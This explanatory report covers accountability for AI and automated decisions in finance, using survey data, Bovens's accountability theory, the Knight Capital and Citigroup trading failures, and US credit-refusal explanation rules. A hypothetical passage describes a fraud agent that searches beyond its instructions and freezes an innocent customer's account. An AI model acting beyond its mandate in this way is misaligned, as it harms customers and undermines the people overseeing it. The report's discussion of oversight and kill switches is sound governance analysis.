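# Who is accountable when AI systems make operational and banking decisions

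## What accountability for an automated decision requires

Financial institutions have long used artificial intelligence, mostly in statistical models that estimate whether a borrower will repay or whether a payment is fraudulent. In the last few years they have added generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. These systems now contribute to decisions that can disrupt people's lives, such as refusing a loan, holding a payment or freezing an account. Accountability is the duty to explain such a decision to someone entitled to judge it and to bear the consequences. This duty has to fall on a person or body because software cannot bear consequences.

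Identifying who is accountable is difficult. A bank that automates a decision usually has staff who review the output, specialists who test the system, an executive in charge, and auditors. A supervisor, which is a public authority that examines banks and can require changes or impose penalties, oversees the bank. Any of these overseers can miss an error or have reasons not to look for one, so someone has to check them too.

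### Models that score and agents that act

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate or score. Suppose a bank runs a fraud model over its current accounts. A customer, Ms Reid, sells her van for £18,000. The money arrives from a stranger, and she sends most of it to a builder the next morning. The model gives her account a score of 0.87. The score has no effect until someone at the bank decides what should happen above a threshold of, say, 0.8. A clerk could phone the customer, or a rule could block the account.

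Suppose the bank gives the clerk's job to an agent. The agent receives the alert, reads three years of Ms Reid's transactions, searches for the stranger's name, classes her as someone who passes on stolen money, freezes the account and sends her a letter. Nobody told it to search for the stranger. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025) distinguishes generative AI, which responds to a prompt with text, code or images, from agentic AI, which can make decisions and take action.

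A rule that acts on a score differs from an AI agent in who chose the action. Whether a human was present is a poor test, since a rule can also freeze accounts without one. With a rule, a person chose the threshold and the response in advance, and a customer's lawyer can ask that person why. With an agent, a person chose the goal and the permissions, but no one specified the series of steps that needs explaining.

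A bank can wrongly freeze an account even when its fraud model performs exactly to specification. Suppose fraudsters use 100 of a bank's 100,000 accounts, and the model flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones (the numbers are invented, but fraud is rare in any realistic case). The model flags 90 fraudulent accounts and 999 honest ones, so about eleven in twelve flagged accounts belong to innocent customers. Whoever decided that a flag was reason enough to freeze an account should explain the wrong freezes.

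Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, played down the novelty of agents in a November speech. He said that delegation is old, and so is the risk that a delegate pursues something other than what the principal wants. That is fair, and human fraud clerks also freeze the wrong accounts. But a bank can question, retrain or dismiss a clerk, and the clerk knows it. When an agent acts, every consequence has to fall on people who did not take the action themselves.

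### How widely financial firms use AI

The most detailed recent count of AI use in finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It is the fourth such survey, and the Bank ran it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. AI use has probably risen, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the mix of respondents and the questions changed. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

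Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, and the figures on agents come from them. Of these, 80% have deployed agents and another 14% plan to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) has the breakdown by how much freedom the agents get (a firm can appear in more than one row):

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
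| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. Most of the agents help staff with office work or write code. About 16% of firms use them to send customers automated messages, and at most 9% use them, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Ms Reid's agent is therefore ahead of common practice, though perhaps not by much, since a freeze under a predefined rule would fit the second row.

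In the 2024 survey, one in fifty uses of AI involved fully autonomous decision-making, The Stack reported. That figure is a share of all the uses that firms listed, whereas the newer 2% is a share of firms, so the two figures give no evidence that autonomy has stood still.

Counts from elsewhere vary widely, which suggests that respondents do not agree on what counts as an agent. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026 and found 30% using agentic AI and 25% piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. A global survey of 300 banking leaders, reported in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), put the figure for agentic AI at 41%. It also found that 42% of banks lack a defined kill switch, a means of stopping an AI system while it is running, and that only 18% have fully embedded their AI governance.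 Two of the survey's three sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI products, so its alarming figures deserve some skepticism.

Operations and IT account for about 31% of the AI systems that UK firms reported. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a similar pattern internationally. Banks use older kinds of AI for credit risk, document handling, fraud detection and internal controls. They are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing work, because they find the systems hard to explain and the risks higher. Insurers use AI to handle claims and price risks, trading firms use it to forecast volatility, and payment companies use it to verify customers' identities.

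### The parts of accountability

The standard academic definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation with an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

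The actor must have an obligation, so a company that publishes a report only when it chooses to is not accountable in this sense. The forum must be a particular person or body. Bovens therefore denies that transparency alone amounts to accountability, since a bank can publish a great deal that no one in particular has the job of reading. The forum must also be able to ask questions. If the bank writes to Ms Reid that it has restricted her account "following a review", she learns of the restriction but has no way to test the decision.

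Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only providing information. He counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, and accepts that a forum may expose a failure and leave the punishment to someone else.

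Bovens's scheme applies to banks, although he was writing about European public bodies and a bank, unlike those bodies, has owners who want a profit and customers who can leave. It applies because the forum does not have to be the actor's boss, and can be a court, for example. An AI agent built on a language model cannot be an actor in his sense, because although it will give reasons on request, no forum can fine it or end its career.

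### Who could answer for the frozen account

Ms Reid's account stays frozen for nine days, her rent payment bounces, and the bank eventually admits that she did nothing wrong. Many people could have to account for what happened.

| Who | What they would have to explain | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on the fraud desk | Why the freeze stood for nine days | Line manager | Discipline or retraining |
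| Business owner, the head of fraud operations | Why the agent had permission to freeze accounts | Senior manager, risk specialists | Lost bonus or job |
| Risk specialist who tested the agent | What the tests covered and what they missed | Head of risk, internal audit | Loss of standing |
| Senior manager for the area | What steps they took to prevent the failure | Board, FCA | Fine or ban |
| Supplier of the AI | How the product behaves and what changed in it | The bank, under contract | Damages, lost business |
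| Internal auditor | Why the audit missed the problem | Board | Replacement |
| Supervisor | Why its examinations missed the problem | Parliament | Public criticism, new legislation |
| Parliament | Whether the law and the supervisor are adequate | Voters | Lost seats |

Each person in the table contributed a little and can point, often truthfully, at someone else. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation to account without working out who did what. It can hold the person at the top to account and leave them to deal with everyone below. It can treat every member of the group as answerable, which Bovens thinks suits small bodies such as cabinets but is otherwise unjust. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. He considers this the fairest, but it is surely the hardest when the contributions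 are a threshold, a permission setting and a supplier's software update. UK regulators can penalise the firm and also pursue a named individual. In October 2026 the FCA repeated that it expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

The FCA's position is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, vendors or language models, according to a summary in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The legal duty therefore stays with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. But the deployer may be unable to meet that duty when the system comes from outside. In the Bank and FCA survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside, according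 to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A bank without that understanding must still explain the system's decisions, but for the most part it can only pass on what the supplier told it.

Ms Reid hardly appears in the table, because almost all the explaining takes place between people she will never meet. She can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, or she can go to court. Even then she may not get a full explanation, because UK money-laundering law can forbid a bank from telling a customer that it has reported a suspicion about her. The bank could then owe the authorities a full explanation for freezing her account but owe her almost none.

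### The three lines

The bank's internal checks follow a scheme called the three lines. The first line is the business unit that takes the risk, in this case fraud operations, which chose the agent and benefits from its speed. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who set limits, test systems before launch and challenge the business when they think it has taken on too much risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines did what they claim to have done. It reports to the board so that the executives it examines do not control the findings.

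The scheme separates the people who gain from a system from the people who judge it, and that separation has some effect in practice. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which followed meetings with firms in late 2025, listed cautious second-line functions and traditional model validation methods among the things slowing AI deployment. The firms had called for updated supervisory expectations on testing. The slowdown is modest evidence that risk specialists have enough standing to delay a deployment.

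But all three lines work for the same employer and rely on the same records. If the agent's log lists the freeze but omits the search that led to it, the fraud desk, the risk specialist and the auditor are all unable to reconstruct the decision. Much of the checking also happens too early to catch Ms Reid's case. DIGIT noted that 94% of the firms that completed the full UK survey have firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. An agent that behaves well in testing can go wrong in its third month if the customers or the supplier's model have changed.

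### Overseers who need overseers

Adding an overseer to check a weak one raises the same doubt about the new overseer. If the risk specialist might approve the agent's decisions without proper review, the bank needs an auditor to check the specialist. The auditor might be lazy, or might want a job in fraud operations next year, so a supervisor checks the auditor. Supervisors have limited staff and can grow close to the firms they examine, so the same reasoning would require someone to check them, with no clear place to stop.

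Bovens describes this structure in democratic government. Voters delegate to members of parliament, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that delegated to it. Each middle link is therefore an actor before the one above and a forum for the one below. Voters are only a forum, and the civil servants who carry out the policy are only actors.

A chain like that can end in two ways without resting on blind trust. One is to make somebody bear the cost of errors. If the bank has to compensate every customer whose account it wrongly freezes, it has a reason to look for wrong freezes even if no auditor checks. The cost has to reach someone with power over the system, though, because a fine paid with shareholders' money may barely affect the head of fraud operations. The costs of different errors also have to be balanced. A bank that pays heavily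 for the frauds it misses and little for the honest customers it locks out will lock out too many, even if everyone in the chain does their job.

The other way is for outsiders to see the evidence. If Ms Reid's lawyer can obtain the agent's log, the threshold and the number of other customers frozen that month, she does not have to trust the auditor or the supervisor. Bovens's point about transparency applies here too, because the evidence has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a judge or an ombudsman. Publishing the log on a website is not enough if no one reads it.

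Adding more overseers is a poor way to make an automated decision accountable. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) noted that the literature alleges accountability "overloads" as well as "deficits", and that the debate tended to be impressionistic because it lacked a yardstick. One way to overload a bank is to make it answer to several overseers with different standards. A fraud agent that readily freezes accounts will please an official who counts stolen money and trouble one who counts customers cut off from their money. Each new overseer also gives the others a little more excuse to assume that someone else has checked.

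The upper end of the British chain of accountability is at least visible. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which questions the financial authorities on Parliament's behalf, had accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) replied that the Bank did not agree. In October, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the committee that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers over AI. These exchanges fit Bovens's description of account-giving, which involves an obligation, questions and a judgement. The consequences are weak, since the committee can embarrass a supervisor but cannot fine one. Above the committee are the voters, who are unlikely to hear about a badly configured fraud agent unless it does enough damage to make the news.

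## Knight Capital's trading failure of 2012

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, sent unintended orders into the US stock market for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Only Knight's own staff and software could limit the loss as it happened, because an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee examines an automated decision long after it takes effect.

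The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, so the account is the regulator's version of events.

### A missed server and 97 emails

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if anything had switched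 it on.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated it. Knight installed the code in stages, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

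At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending automated emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The wording might even have reassured someone who did not know the software's history.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of child orders, which produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but the router never received that information. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

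### Ten million dollars a minute

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. Popper (2012), writing in the *New York Times* the next day, gave a similar rate based on Knight's first estimate of $440 million. Knight took the loss when it sold off the unwanted shares, so the positions are a better guide to how fast the problem grew. They totaled $6.65 billion, or nearly $2.5 million a second. On these averages, a five-minute delay while a manager worked out the problem and found someone with authority to act would have added about $740 million of unwanted positions and $50 million of losses.

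Staff had far more time before the market opened. Knight could have corrected the fault in the 89 minutes after the first email without losing anything on these trades.

Once trading started, Knight had what is now called a human on the loop, meaning that the system acted alone while people watched and could step in. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

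Knight remained independent for less than a year after the failure. Its market value had fallen to $253 million by 2 August 2012, according to InvestmentNews' *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients*. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported a third-quarter loss of $764.3 million, including $143 million for damage to Knight's brand and competitive position. In July 2013, Knight's parent company merged with a rival, GETCO.

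### The market access rule

In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The rule imposes duties that begin before an order leaves the firm (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

The broker must set a maximum exposure in advance for each customer and for itself. Before an order is sent, the broker's systems must reject it if it would exceed a limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give its staff's views, add that these checks must be automated wherever an electronic system helps carry out the trade. A broker chooses its own dollar limits but should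 be able to justify them.

Knight's clearest failure was in its trading controls. It had no firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block a trade. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight also had no control that compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it.

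The rule requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot raise its own. A broker may use tools from an exchange or an outside vendor, but SEC staff say it cannot rely only on the provider's assurance that they work. The SEC did not accuse Knight of breaking this part of the rule. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, lists other firms that relied on vendors' controls without understanding how they operated.

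At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In Knight's reviews, the compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, but it did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault but did not examine more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders.

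The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than stating that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls were compliant. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements beforehand and also believed the controls were compliant. These statements gave little assurance because the reviews behind them had not considered a failure of the router.

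The SEC censured Knight and fined it $12 million, about what the firm lost every 70 seconds, on average, during the failure. The order names no individual as a respondent, whereas UK rules can make a named manager personally answerable. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The order also required Knight to hire an independent consultant and adopt the consultant's recommendations. Knight paid the consultant but could not dismiss them without SEC staff's approval. The consultant had to send the report to the SEC and Knight at the same time, and could not take other work from Knight for two years after the engagement ended. These terms reduced the consultant's incentive to please Knight, a common problem when a firm pays for its own review.

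Compliance seems cheap next to a failure on this scale. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, an aggregator's summary of an SEC notice, the SEC estimates that compliance takes each of 500 brokers about 160 hours a year. With equipment, the estimates total roughly $46 million a year, a tenth of what Knight lost in one morning. These estimates probably leave out much of the cost of building the controls.

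### Citigroup's 711 warnings

An alert informs a person, and the action goes ahead unless that person intervenes. A hard limit blocks the action, and the person attempting it cannot override the block. Many trading systems also have soft limits, which pause an order until the trader clicks to continue. A mistaken sale at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 tested all three.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the basket's value, which created orders to sell $444 billion of shares. The figure the trader used to check the total depended on a data feed that was down. The software substituted a price of minus one, so the screen showed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

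A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The sale then passed through Citigroup's automatic controls (the FCA's rounded figures do not add up exactly):

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
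|---|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard limits cancelled them at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic checks suspended them during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| They remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Citigroup's automatic controls blocked more than $400 billion in sales, while the soft warnings stopped none. Luckily, the trader had also chosen an algorithm designed to spread the sale over the day, which helped limit the damage. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of trading, and the bank lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute.

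Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but London had none. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket, so a basket of 349 orders could reach almost $700 billion without breaching it.

The monitoring teams also failed to catch the mistake before the trader did. The usual monitoring desk was on scheduled leave and had handed over to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders while it was calling trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market had dropped. A separate team's system filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and the team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the sale.

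Earlier warnings had not led Citigroup to close the gap either. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, records that Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that managers were not monitoring overrides of soft limits. The authority had also criticised Citigroup's controls repeatedly since 2018. Citigroup added the missing hard limit in London eleven days after the mistaken sale, so the delay probably had more to do with priorities than technical difficulty. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, after discounts for settling. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority, described the authority's part of the case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

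### What carries over to AI agents

Neither failure involved modern AI. Knight's router and Citigroup's algorithm followed fixed instructions, and in both cases a person made the original mistake. But a bank that lets an AI agent move money or freeze accounts also has to decide who responds when the system goes wrong, and how quickly.

If the fraud agent that froze Ms Reid's account normally freezes 40 accounts a day and one morning freezes 400, emailing an alert to a shared mailbox would repeat Knight's mistake. Someone on shift has to be responsible for the alert, with cover for holidays and the authority to suspend the agent. The absence of an alert also doesn't prove that a system is safe. In May 2021 Citigroup's systems sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that a software bug had disabled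 the control that checked for duplicate orders, so it raised no alert.

Actions that are limited individually also need a limit on their total. An agent with permission to refund up to £200 per customer could pay out £2 million over 10,000 conversations without breaking its rules. But a cap on total freezes would leave some victims unprotected during a real wave of fraud, so someone must be able to raise it and then remember to lower it. Citigroup loosened one of its price checks from 5% to 15% when the pandemic began and did not review the change until after the mistaken sale, more than two years later.

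A bank also has to test how it would stop the agent. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders. After the stop, the bank still has to deal with what the agent has already done. Knight still had billions of dollars of positions to sell after its router stopped, and a halted fraud agent might leave accounts frozen with no one assigned to review them.

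The market access rule is harder to copy for AI agents. A broker can send every order through one final checkpoint and measure its size in dollars or shares. An agent may act through email, payment systems and customer records, and the harm from wrongly freezing an account has no obvious unit. The agent may also act in a way the limit does not cover, such as splitting one large payment into several small ones.

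A second technician's review, which Knight lacked, would also be less useful for an AI agent. At Knight, the reviewer could have compared the eight servers and seen that one was different. An agent built on a language model can misjudge a customer even when every server has the right software, and it may judge the same case differently the next time.

AI agents that handle customers usually work more slowly than an order router, so people have more time to step in if something alerts them to a problem. Knight was losing its own money and knew within the hour that something was badly wrong. A bank that wrongly freezes 300 accounts loses little at first and may learn of the mistake only when customers complain.

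## Refused loans and the customer's right to an explanation

A lender may never discover that it wrongly refused a loan, because it learns which of its borrowers fail to repay but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The refused customer is often the only person with a strong reason to question the decision. US law has entitled refused customers to a statement of reasons since the 1970s, and EU law now entitles them to a different kind of explanation.

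### How a score becomes a refusal

A traditional credit scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as how long she has held a credit card, and adds them up. Newer machine-learning models find more complicated patterns in the data, but they also produce a score. In both cases, the lender uses the score to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, and refuses anyone below a cutoff.

The lender sets the pass mark as a business decision. Suppose it earns $400 when a borrower repays and loses $6,000 when one defaults. It breaks even on a group of borrowers when 6.25% of them default, so it would refuse an applicant with a 7% chance of default. Of 100 such applicants, 93 would have repaid. As with the frozen accounts, an accurate model can still lead to the wrong result for most of the people affected.

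Some refusals don't come from the score. Many lenders have automatic rules, such as refusing anyone who has recently gone bankrupt. Some also send borderline scores to an employee, who decides. To explain a refusal, a lender therefore has to know at which stage it happened.

### What US lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age, and requires them to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. A refusal is an "adverse action", and the lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to request them.

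The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan must be specific and include the principal ones. According to the text of Regulation B on BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, the lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If an automatic rule caused the refusal, the lender has to name the factor that triggered it. If an employee refused someone whose score had passed, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. If the score was borderline, they must come from both the score and the assessment. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

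The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Under the commentary, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also requires lenders to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how her car relates to repaying a loan.

### One applicant with two possible main reasons

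Suppose Mr Tran applies for a car loan from a lender whose scorecard has only two factors. He gets 10 points for card use (the share of his credit card limits he has borrowed) and 20 for credit history. The pass mark is 64, so the lender refuses him. To find the main reason, the lender compares his points with other people's.

| | Card use | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Tran | 10 | 20 | 30 |
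| Average of applicants just above the pass mark | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Mr Tran's shortfall against them | 15 | **20** | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| Mr Tran's shortfall against them | **25** | 18 | 43 |

Mr Tran's main problem is his credit history when he is compared with applicants who only just passed, but his card use when he is compared with all applicants. The official commentary accepts both comparisons, describing the first group as applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". It also allows any other method that gives results substantially similar to either. Since the two comparisons can disagree, as they do here, lenders have considerable room to choose which reasons they give. The commentary does not require them to disclose which comparison they used.

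If there were only two factors, the lender would probably list both, but with 20, the choice of comparison could determine which four appear in the letter. The CFPB commentary also allows the lender to calculate the averages when it develops the scorecard, so the stated reasons could depend on who applied several years earlier.

The comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful to Mr Tran, because it is closer to what he needs. But fixing the main reason might not get him the loan. His total would be 50 if he raised his credit history score to 40 points, or 55 if he instead raised his card use score to 35. Both are below 64, and he could reasonably feel misled when the lender refused him again.

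### Finding reasons in a more complex model

On this scorecard, the lender can subtract one number from another. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the lender has to estimate how much each contributed.

One widely used method relies on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and replaces that person's facts with Mr Tran's, one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The order can affect these changes, so the method averages them over every possible order. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations of facts to score, so software usually approximates the result.

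Suppose a new model works like the scorecard but also deducts 12 points from anyone who combines heavy card use with a short credit history. If card use changes first, the deduction appears only when credit history changes, so the whole deduction is attributed to credit history. If credit history changes first, it is attributed to card use. Shapley values average the two orders and assign 6 points to each factor. But Mr Tran could recover all 12 points by fixing either problem, so the 6 understates what he would gain from paying off his cards.

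The choice of method does not determine which comparison to use either. Shapley values for the original scorecard exactly match the shortfalls in the table, but they still depend on whether the applicant is compared with the average applicant or with someone who barely passed.

Another approach is to look for the smallest change that would turn the refusal into an approval. This is closer to what most customers want to know, but there may be dozens of such changes, and the lender has to choose which to mention. Some are useless to the customer, such as having opened a bank account ten years earlier.

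### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB twice warned lenders against using complexity as an excuse for not explaining refusals. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a law firm's summary, explains that lenders using them still owe customers their reasons. If a model is so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone, using the model may itself break the law. According to The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, this applied to any use of such models in a credit decision.

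Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB took the position that a lender could not rely on the checklist if the reasons on it did not accurately and specifically describe why the lender had refused the applicant.

The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would review the documents, but would not enforce or rely on them in the meantime.

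The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the withdrawal notice does not question the content of any of the documents. That is a generous reading, because the bureau claimed that its guidance had "in many instances" adopted interpretations that conflicted with the statute. But the bureau's two examples concerned fees for account information and wage advances, not refused loans.

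The withdrawal probably changed enforcement more than the law. The commentary still required accurate reasons in August 2026, and a lender cannot describe its reasons accurately if it cannot identify them. But in the Federal Register notice, the bureau said it would cut its enforcement to what statutes require, partly because other federal agencies and the states could act instead.

### Inaccurate reasons at Earnest

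Two months later, in July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Her office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) summarises the case, and the settlement itself, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the details. Earnest denied the allegations, and because it settled, no court decided whether they were true.

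Several allegations concerned Earnest's adverse action notices. When employees refused an applicant, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out factors that Earnest's models scored, such as the applicant's type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The application then went to an employee, who had to work out why the scoring model had refused it without insight into how the model had reached its result.

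Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model also used the average loan default rate of the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Lawyers call this disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral rule has unequal results for a protected group. Even an accurate notice would not have revealed the disparity, since a student could learn that her college's default rate had counted against her without learning how it affected other applicants.

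Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that any new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules, which might have caught problems like this. The officer never received one, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Earnest also allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact, and until June 2023 it automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card.

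Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using both college default rates and school rankings, and end the green card rule. It also has to:

- use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, to assess borrowers;
- be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every individual notice;
- test its models for discrimination each year and keep records of automated decisions for four years;
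- review its own compliance, report the results to the attorney general, and then report annually for three more years.

The requirement to check each reason is demanding and directly addresses the alleged failure. The settlement does less for people Earnest had already refused. It does not require Earnest to reconsider old applications or send corrected notices. The money went to the state, and the attorney general can choose whether to pass any of it on to consumers.

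### Apple Card customers without a right to reasons

Some customers have no legal right to an explanation even when a lender's decision clearly disadvantages them. Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

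The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical technique, to compare men and women with similar finances. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact.

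Spouses who share money can still have very different credit records. For example, one might be named on the mortgage while the other has only one credit card. The department also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. The bank could do so every time, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments.

The size of the dataset makes the finding fairly convincing, but the department published no regression results for outsiders to check. The comparison also takes credit characteristics as given, though the department acknowledged that these can reflect past discrimination. A model that treats equal credit records equally can therefore still leave women worse off on average.

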